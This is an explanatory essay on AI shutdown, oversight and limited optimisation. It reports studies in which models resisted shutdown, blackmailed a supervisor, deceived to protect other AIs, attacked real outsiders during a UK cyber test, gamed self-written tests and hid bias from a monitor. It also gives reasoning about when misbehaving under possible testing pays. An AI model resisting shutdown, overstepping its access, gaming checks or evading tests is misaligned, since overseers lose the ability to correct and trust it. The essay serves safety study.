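Gallow also tests instrumental convergence by supposing that an agent's desires are random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. The bias towards having more choices later fits Turner's results, but Gallow stresses that having more choices isn't the same as having more power in the ordinary sense. The bias towards keeping present desires is controversial. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing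 Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose we replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the hallway example, if Dreamland had ten states, the best policy would go there ten times in thirteen. Taken literally, this means we could easily solve the problem by adding harmless states. A more natural response is that a sensible agent would see that the ten states are nearly the same and value them similarly. But then we can't treat each state's value as a separate draw, which also casts doubt on the original figure of one in four.

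Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also rejects the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. He imagines finding an unattended albino snake. He has never faced this exact situation, but he has learned not to steal, so he wouldn't take it. Language models also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. Similarly, a model that has learned to respect shutdown requests in some settings may respect them in others.

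This undermines the figure of *n*/(*n*+1), but part of Krakovna and Kramar's argument still holds. An agent can behave well in training whether or not its goals favour shutdown, so it matters what the training covered. Thorstad accepts that it is reasonable to worry that current training includes too little experience with shutdown requests.

His demand for evidence of catastrophe also matters less for alignment than for existential risk. An agent that ignores a legitimate order to stop so that it can finish a spreadsheet is misaligned, even if nobody gets hurt. The claim about alignment requires only that agents sometimes pursue these instrumental goals against their principals' wishes, which researchers can test directly.

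### How do language models respond to shutdown?

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

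These models were told to finish the problems and were not told to accept shutdown, so they may have been following instructions. The runs that added an instruction to allow shutdown are more informative. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt made clear that it should allow shutdown even with the task unfinished, and fell to 2% when the prompt put this above all other instructions. Across all their prompts, Schlatter and colleagues saw rates as high as 97% despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Thorstad points out that one of the thirteen models accounts for most of the problem.

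ScienceAlert reports that the Palisade Research team suspects the cause was a drive to complete the task rather than a will to survive. That is compatible with instrumental convergence, which predicts that agents will value survival as a means to other goals, such as finishing a list of problems.

Unclear instructions may be a simpler explanation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this by telling three leading models that they should let the shutdown happen by continuing to request the next problem. All resistance disappeared, even when the models learned that the shutdown would erase them to make way for a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive. They don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere, and think resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

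Anthropic researchers led by Aengus Lynch built a harsher scenario, in which Claude 4 learned from fictional company emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The team tested 16 models as email agents with harmless goals, such as promoting American manufacturing. Lawfare reports that essentially all of them were willing to attempt serious misconduct to avoid replacement or shutdown. The researchers were testing what models would do if misconduct were necessary, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary work.

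Instrumental convergence doesn't obviously explain every case. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) describes experiments in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems, though nobody had told them to. Keeping another system running helps a model with its own task only if the task depends on that system. The models may instead have been imitating the loyalty between people found in their training data.

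*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models 63,000 times. Each test inserted a request to stop into a recording of an agent working on one of 150 software tasks, at one of ten points and in one of six wordings. The agent could use a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. Agents failed to comply 0.8% of the time on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers, and 3.6% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.

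The team also repeated some of the tests without a signature check, and hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Ignored real request, with check | Ignored real request, no check | Obeyed fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
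| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the real shutdown requests it couldn't verify, but it also resisted almost every fake one. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more obedient, but a stranger could easily stop it. Some apparent shutdown resistance may therefore be sensible caution about who is giving the order.

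Some agents carried on even after the check had confirmed the request, so caution doesn't explain all of the failures. These cases made up 61% of the failures in the developer conversations. Some agents said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry, and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Agents were most willing to stop when they heard that someone had cancelled the task, as you would expect if they were resisting to finish it. But the wording of that request may just have been more persuasive.

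The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but they cover only goals given in the agents' instructions. An agent with a misaligned goal from training might resist more. Biyani and colleagues also measured only what agents did after being asked to stop, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score.

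## Why is it hard to oversee a general agent?

An off switch helps only if somebody notices a reason to use it. That requires oversight, in which people, or tools they use, check what a system does and correct it. A general agent is hard to oversee because it can act faster and more often than people can check, and some of its work may be beyond what the checker can judge. Tests cover only a few of the situations it will meet, and a capable agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

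### Too much to read

In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, searched its old test records for misbehaviour it had missed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing nearly four million messages. At 30 seconds a message, one person would need almost 17 working years to read them. After separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic used a model to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

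Checking a sample of an agent's actions takes less time than checking them all, but it works best when misbehavior is repeated. If a supervisor checks one action in a hundred at random, and the agent misbehaves a hundred times, the supervisor has a 63% chance of catching it at least once. If the agent misbehaves only once, in a way that can't be undone, the chance is 1%, and the supervisor finds out afterwards. Having people approve each action in advance would avoid the delay, but it would take up the same scarce human attention.

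Some of the failures so far happened because nobody was monitoring the agents. In 2026, agents being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all affected outside systems, for different technical reasons. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored." Automatic monitors can read as fast as agents write, so this difficulty is partly a matter of effort and money, but somebody still has to know whether the monitors' judgements are right.

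### Work that the checker can't judge

Checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, even if a computer took a week to find them. But a long legal strategy or a new design for a chemical plant can be hard to check, because its flaws may show only years later or only to an expert.

Training makes this worse, since it rewards whatever the checker approves. Suppose one candidate answer in a hundred is wrong but convincing. A checker who sees a typical answer will rarely be fooled. But an agent that searches 500 candidates for the most convincing one has a 99% chance of finding at least one of these wrong answers, so the checker's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of accuracy on the answers the agent selects.

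Researchers have tried to find out how far a weak overseer can get. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on answers from a much smaller model, mistakes included. They measured how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{overseer}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{overseer}}$$

The ceiling is GPT-4's score after training on correct answers. If the overseer scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the overseer's score and the ceiling. Students typically recovered roughly half the gap on language tasks with an overseer at the level of GPT-2, and a change to the training method raised that to nearly 80%. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% when the task was predicting which chatbot replies people prefer,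 a task much closer to real oversight.

In another approach, called debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. However, these judges could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with having the judge answer alone, and found mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

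The least encouraging results come from contests in which the stronger system tries to win. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) rated models on the Elo scale used in chess and estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger. A chess player with that advantage should take about 91% of the points. The overseer's estimated success rates were 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% at finding a flaw deliberately hidden in code and 9.4% in a war game.

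The research resolves this difficulty only in part. Weak supervision can draw out abilities that a strong model already has, provided the model isn't trying to mislead anyone, as GPT-4 wasn't in the OpenAI experiment. If it is trying to, a large gap in ability seems to favour the model. All these experiments used models that are now old. Newer ones would be better overseers but presumably also better deceivers, so it isn't clear how the results would change.

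### Why would an agent take over its own reward?

A common plan is to build a chain in which each system oversees one slightly stronger than itself. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, told the Center for AI Policy that he doesn't expect this to work if the systems are reinforcement learners. A sufficiently powerful one could seize the machinery that delivers reward and set every system's reward to the maximum, which would leave its overseers no reason to object. Cohen is far more hopeful about systems that only imitate people, because a chain of those would be much like a human organisation.

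The reasoning behind this comes from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). Cohen explains it with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is with perfect accuracy. A camera films the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

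The agent has to work out what produces reward. One theory is that reward follows the number on the box, and another is that it follows the number the camera records. The two theories predict the same rewards as long as nobody touches the equipment, so no amount of normal experience can show which is right. The agent could test them by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The reward would then jump to 1, as the camera theory predicts.

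Trying this is worthwhile even for an agent that doubts the camera theory. Say the box reads 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that the camera is what counts. The agent loses at most one step's reward, or 0.6, by running the experiment, and its expected gain is about 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40. The problem is that the agent can't tell the message from what it describes, even though the box is always right and the designers made no mistake in choosing the measure.

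Once the agent controls its reward signal, it can lose reward only if someone takes that control away. It can never eliminate that risk, but it can always reduce it further by spending more energy and resources. So even a reward with a fixed maximum gives the agent an open-ended goal. Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably take over human infrastructure and probably cause human extinction as a side effect.

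The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its surroundings work.
2. It deals with uncertainty rationally, so it experiments when the information is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong bias, before it sees any evidence, against the theory that the signal itself is the goal.
4. Testing that theory is cheap.
5. If nothing in theory rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
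6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Most of the dispute is about the third assumption. Turner's warning about his own theorems applies here too, since an agent trained to be helpful might want to help and ignore the reward signal. Many people would also refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences. Cohen accepts that the assumption fits people badly but thinks it fits capable reinforcement learners well, because an agent that considers different possible sources of its reward will collect more of it in a complicated world.

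An agent that has only ever seen a chessboard would need a far more complicated theory to attribute its reward to the computer that keeps the score than to winning at chess. A more general agent, which already models offices, cameras and computers, could attribute its reward to that computer without making its theory much more complicated.

Designers can also try to make number 4 false, for example by having the agent care only about a period too short for it to gain from tampering. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes design principles that can remove the incentive to tamper. Physically isolating the agent is an attempt to make number 5 false.

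It is also unclear how much the argument applies to language models. It covers agents that are still learning from reward or that came out of training with reward as their goal. A finished language model usually receives no reward while it works, so it has no reward signal to take control of. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that language models were technically reinforcement learners but owed their strength to imitating human text. Developers now train models heavily with reinforcement learning, which makes his point less reassuring.

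### What tests leave out

If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests). At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 of them. This estimate assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the agent's future work, which is unlikely for a general agent because nobody can list its tasks in advance.

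Results can also depend on how testers set up the scenario. UK AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage research on AI safety. Neither model attempted it spontaneously, but when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it at roughly twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6. A tester who looked only for spontaneous sabotage would have found none. UK AISI stresses that it tried a limited number of scenarios and can't rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

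### Can a test be both safe and informative?

An agent that wanted to escape human control would have good reason to behave well under examination. Suppose that it gains *G* if it misbehaves in the real world and loses *L* if it does so in a test, and that it puts the probability of being in a test at *q*. Misbehaving pays only if

$$(1-q)\,G>q\,L$$

If an agent would lose ten times as much by misbehaving in a test as it could gain by misbehaving outside one, it will misbehave only when it thinks the chance that it is being tested is below one in eleven. UK AISI raises a related worry, that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its methods might then miss the sabotage.

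Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, turn this into a policy argument about long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long period. To learn whether such an agent would escape control if it could, a tester has to give it a chance to escape. If the chance is real, a sufficiently capable agent may escape. If the chance is fake, the agent may notice and pass the test whether or not it is safe, in which case the tester learns nothing about its safety.

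Testers could try to keep the agent from noticing the test, but Cohen thinks tricking ever more advanced agents would work only until one of them saw through it. Years of good results with agents that couldn't recognise the test wouldn't show how the first agent that could recognise it would behave. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban if researchers found a way to verify that such an agent was safe.

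The argument seems right for an agent that has something to hide and can reliably spot a test. It applies much less to an agent that fails tests openly, as current models still do. It also concerns only tests of behaviour. If researchers could read an agent's goals directly from its network, behaving well in tests wouldn't hide them, but nobody can yet do this reliably. The term "sufficiently capable" would be the hardest part of the proposal to put into practice, because a regulator would have to set the threshold using some measure of ability, and the agent might deliberately underperform on that too.

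### The UK test of July 2026

UK AISI faced both sides of the dilemma within a few months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards against hacking, so there was a real opportunity to do harm.

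UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against outsiders, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Anthropic found such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute's security team had discovered the problem by noticing unusual data leaving its systems.

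Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute didn't yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They studied the model's actions and reasoning, and asked it about the scope of its task.

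Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in July, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. A simple misunderstanding doesn't account for this, because the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. It also did not attack less often when the researchers told it the target was a real person with no connection to the test, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic, which did its own analysis, called the July conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

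The people in the replays really were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, but for bad reasons. In July, however, it had reasoned the same way about real people. That supports the recommendation of Järviniemi and colleagues that testers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. They found similar but weaker results in models from other developers. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept them.

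Mythos 5's failure differs somewhat from the one Cohen predicts, in which an agent behaves well because it recognises a test. Mythos 5 behaved badly after deciding it was in one. The newer Claude models look more like Cohen's agent, because they attacked less in the replays and more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

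One could compare the runs in which a newer model's output mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. A low attack rate in both would support the training explanation but not prove it, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Testing the newer models with real targets would give a clearer answer, but it would put real people at risk again.

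## Can an agent be made to pursue its objective within limits?

Tests can miss an agent's worst behaviour, and people can't check everything it does. Some researchers have therefore tried to make a flawed objective less dangerous even if nobody notices the flaw. Their designs limit how hard the agent optimises, how much it disturbs its surroundings along the way, or how far ahead it plans.

### Stopping at good enough

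The plan that scores highest on a flawed measure is often a bad one (Goodhart's law), so it seems natural to build an agent that doesn't look for the highest score. One such agent, a satisficer, takes the first option that scores above some threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to Herbert Simon's work in 1956.

Suppose the agent told to paint every car pink is a satisficer, which can stop once 95% of them are pink. Hiring painters in every city might achieve that, and so would building self-replicating machines that spray everything in sight. Both plans meet the threshold, and the agent has no reason to prefer the milder one, so it takes whichever it thinks of first. A higher threshold makes this worse, because at 99.99% the painters would probably fail and only drastic plans would be left.

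Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, try to supply that reason. Their agent aims for a target range, such as ten apples or oranges at no more than one euro each. Many ways of shopping would meet the target, and the agent chooses among them using separate safety criteria that favour conservative behaviour. The algorithm is guaranteed to hit any achievable target, but it needs a complete model of a finite world in which no situation ever recurs. The target applies only to averages, so a shopper who tosses a coin and buys either nothing or twenty pieces of fruit would meet it. Avoiding such extremes therefore depends on the safety criteria.

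### Choosing at random from the better plans

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of limited agent, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution *P*, which gives the probability of each plan under behaviour that people already trust, such as that of human traders. It ranks the plans by its objective, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random, weighted by *P*. With *q* = 1%, it does about as well as the best of a hundred plans drawn from *P*.

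*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random apple is very likely fine, but a maximiser might pick the rotten one every time if it scored highest.

The safety guarantee follows from how the sampling works. When the quantilizer throws away everything outside the top fraction *q*, it has to scale up the remaining probabilities by 1/*q* so that they still add up to one. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* does, which can be zero but not negative, and let *Q* be the quantilizer's distribution. Then

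$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c]$$

If one in 100,000 ordinary plans is disastrous and *q* is 1%, the risk is at most one in 1,000 per choice. The risk is that high only if every disastrous plan ranks in the top 1%. The designers don't need to know which plans are disastrous, or even what the disaster would be. This is a large advantage over listing forbidden actions.

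But the bound covers only a single choice. At a risk of one in 1,000 per choice, an agent that makes 1,000 independent choices has a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1% for a person who picks ordinary plans. The probability can increase even more for disasters that take several steps. Suppose one requires three unusual actions in a row, each of which a person would take one time in 1,000. A person would complete the sequence one time in a billion. A quantilizer that samples afresh at each step can make each action 100 times as likely, which raises the probability of the sequence to one in 1,000.

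Designers can avoid this by having the agent sample once from complete plans, so that the factor of 100 applies to the whole project. But the agent then gets very little help from optimisation. Over a year-long project, it would do about as well as the best of a hundred ordinary people who each tried once, and much of the interest in general agents comes from the hope that they will do better than that.

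The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If one ordinary plan in 100 is disastrous, then with *q* = 1% the bound is 100%, because the top 1% of plans could all be disasters. Turner and Tadepalli analyse a quantilizer whose base distribution makes every outcome equally likely. In the earlier hallway example, a uniform choice avoids shutdown three times out of four, and so does the quantilizer when averaged over random goals. Sampling doesn't prevent this because it only makes behaviour unlikely if that behaviour is rare in the base distribution. To make avoiding shutdown rare, the base distribution would have to come from people or systems that accept shutdown.

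*Embedded Agency* points out that nobody has a general method for finding a distribution that deserves this trust. It also warns that a bad choice could look fine until it suddenly failed, and that a quantilizer able to build a new agent might have no reason to make the new agent a quantilizer. Designers must also choose how selective the agent should be. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent that picks at random among options above a reward threshold. Its designers have to set the threshold by hand, and the paper leaves open how an agent could adjust it from experience.

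### Staying close to an imitation of trusted people

Developers of language models already use a looser limit of this sort. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the model for drifting too far from the text predictor it started as. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy π and a base policy β, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\text{actions})}{\beta(\text{actions})}\right]$$

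A quantilizer makes each plan it keeps 1/*q* times as likely, so its divergence is ln(1/*q*) nats, or about 4.6 nats for *q* = 1%. A limit of 10 nats allows roughly as much selection as choosing the best of 22,000 plans.

If β were an exact copy of trusted people, this would be a strong safeguard. Anything they would never do would have zero probability under β, so an agent that did it would have an infinite divergence. In practice, β is only an imitation of them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters.

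An ideal imitator weighs every possible explanation of the human data and gives more weight to simpler ones. One explanation is that people behave as they always have. Another is that they behave that way until some new kind of event happens, and from then on do whatever maximises reward. The data fit both equally well because the event hasn't happened yet. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second explanation has at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the first. An agent allowed to diverge modestly from the imitator can therefore wait for a new event and then behave as the second explanation predicts. The switch uses some of the allowed divergence once, and maximising reward for the rest of the agent's life uses almost no more.

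More training data hardly helps. It rules out some triggers, but simple new events keep happening, as self-driving car developers have found with road conditions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, and the safe budget grows just as slowly.

No real language model is an ideal imitator, so the researchers also ran an experiment. The language model Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played the teacher. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded, and had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a transcript of 256 tokens (fragments of text). It learned to send empty messages, which tended to draw empty replies that the sentiment scorer rated as neutral, worth 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent also switched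 from double to single line spacing, which let it fit in more empty exchanges.

The agent used most of its budget early, to establish the silence, and little afterwards. Real teachers surely answer students with repeated silence in fewer than one conversation in 22,000, so the agent had probably strayed much further from human behaviour than the 10-nat figure indicates. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7%.

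A silent teacher is far from catastrophic, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems were too weak to test the theory fully. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, whereas the theory predicts that reward-maximising behaviour is itself simple. The experiment does support the claim that a small divergence from an imitator is enough for an agent to produce simple behaviour that people would almost never show. It also suggests measuring divergence over a whole episode, since a small allowance per token can add up to enough for a permanent change.

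The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the humans assigns it. If one model puts the chances of two actions at 70% and 30%, and another puts them at 60% and 40%, the imitator uses 60% and 30%. In the remaining 10% of cases it asks a person for help. If the true model of the humans is among the plausible ones, requiring an agent to stay close to this imitator limits it at least as strictly as requiring it to stay close to the humans. The requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

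Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that limiting an agent's effort in general is worthwhile. They say that satisficers and quantilizers would lose a lot of performance because they weaken the agent's planning and execution uniformly, restraining it as much when it chooses a font as when it chooses a chemical. This is their judgement, not a measured result, and they note that hardly anyone has tested such designs in leading models. But it fits the other evidence. Developers can tolerate a loose KL penalty, which leaves plenty of room for gaming, while a limit tight enough to give real guarantees would keep the agent close to ordinary human performance.

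### Penalising side effects

An impact penalty is more selective because it penalises the agent for disturbing things, not for optimising hard. But a disturbance is hard to define without listing everything people care about. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses this by measuring what the agent could still achieve. Spilling paint on a factory floor makes it harder to reach any goal that needs a clean floor, and breaking a machine rules out everything the machine could make. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one once its designers have corrected its objective.

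The designers give the agent its main reward *R* and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal *i*, let *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) be the most the agent could achieve on that goal after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

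where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent facing shutdown could disable its off switch for free, because staying on would leave it more able to achieve every auxiliary goal.

The penalty needs a baseline to compare the agent's actions with. If the baseline were the world as it was at the start, the pink-cars agent would be penalised for every car that somebody else sold or scrapped. Using the world as it would be if the agent had never acted avoids this, but gives the agent an incentive to undo good work. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Once it has the reward, it can lower its penalty by putting the vase back to be destroyed. Similarly, the painting agent might collect its reward for a pink car and then respray it in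 the old colour. The formula therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent has no reason to cancel earlier effects.

Suppose the painting agent has three auxiliary goals, λ is 0.67, and someone offers it self-replicating paint machines, which would do the main task slightly better than a spray gun. The numbers below are made up.

| Action | Main reward | Attainable on the three goals after acting | Attainable after waiting | Final score |
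|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray one car | 1.0 | 29.4 | 30 | 0.99 |
| Accept the machines, offer ends today | 1.1 | 75 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Accept the machines, offer stays open | 1.1 | 75 | 74 | 1.09 |

If the offer ends today, accepting the machines would greatly increase the agent's power, and the penalty makes the spray gun the better choice. If the offer stays open, the agent could accept it a moment later. Waiting therefore leaves the agent almost as powerful as accepting does, and the penalty for accepting nearly disappears.

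Turner and colleagues describe the same weakness in a simpler case, where an agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately adds a penalty of only 1 unit before scaling. If the comparison were with actually being shut down, the penalty would be 250 units at the discount rate they used. They address this by simulating several steps of inaction and comparing the results, so that the comparison includes the shutdown. That wouldn't help with an offer that stays open longer than the simulation.

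They tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. It normally had 30 random auxiliary goals, though five were enough in the crate world. The designers never told it what counted as a side effect. A version without a model for simulating inaction failed the off-switch test, for the reason above.

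The results were also sensitive to λ. With small values, the agent pushed the crate into the corner. With λ above 1, it never finished tasks that ended when it reached the goal, because ending the episode removed its ability to achieve anything else. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) automates this by adjusting λ while the agent works, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This guarantee is useful for mistakes that people can repair, but less useful for disasters that would be unacceptable even once.

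The penalty depends on what the agent can do, not on what people notice, so altering people's brains to hide the paint wouldn't reduce it. But the penalty doesn't directly measure harm to people. Running over a stranger might barely affect the painting agent's ability to reach its random goals, though the effect could be large in a tiny grid world. Many things people want from general agents, such as curing a disease or building a power grid, would vastly change what is achievable. A strong penalty would discourage these too, unless the designers could separate the intended effect from the rest.

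### Planning one step at a time

Much of the worst behaviour described in earlier sections takes several steps. For example, an agent might loosen a safety check now to benefit from it later. An agent that doesn't care about later rewards has no reason to do this, but it also has no reason to do useful preparation, such as gathering data before writing a report.

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as a way around this in 2014. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks the action its human operator would rate most highly on reflection. The agent can still take actions whose benefits come much later, as long as the operator sees why those actions are a good idea.

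Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives credit only for the immediate reward *r<sup>I</sup>* and the overseer's judgement *r<sup>A</sup>* of how useful the step will be:

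$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\left[\,r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\,\right]$$

An early step that secretly makes a later reward easier to get earns nothing extra, even if the overseer never discovers the trick.

In the main experiment, the model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, and another model scored them on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. It then wrote the program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for long programs. The team used 649 of its 1,149 problems for training. Because the model was already good at such problems, the team told it to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve.

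After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. All ten tests were correct and the program passed every one. Later in training it moved on to programs that returned a fixed value. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the cheating model but did better on separate, high-quality tests across ten runs of each method. Both models were rewarded in the same way, except that under ordinary reinforcement learning the reward for the program also counted towards writing the tests.

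In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A model given ordinary training scored above that limit and almost never triggered a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances in a more negative tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A model trained with MONA scored close to the limit, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

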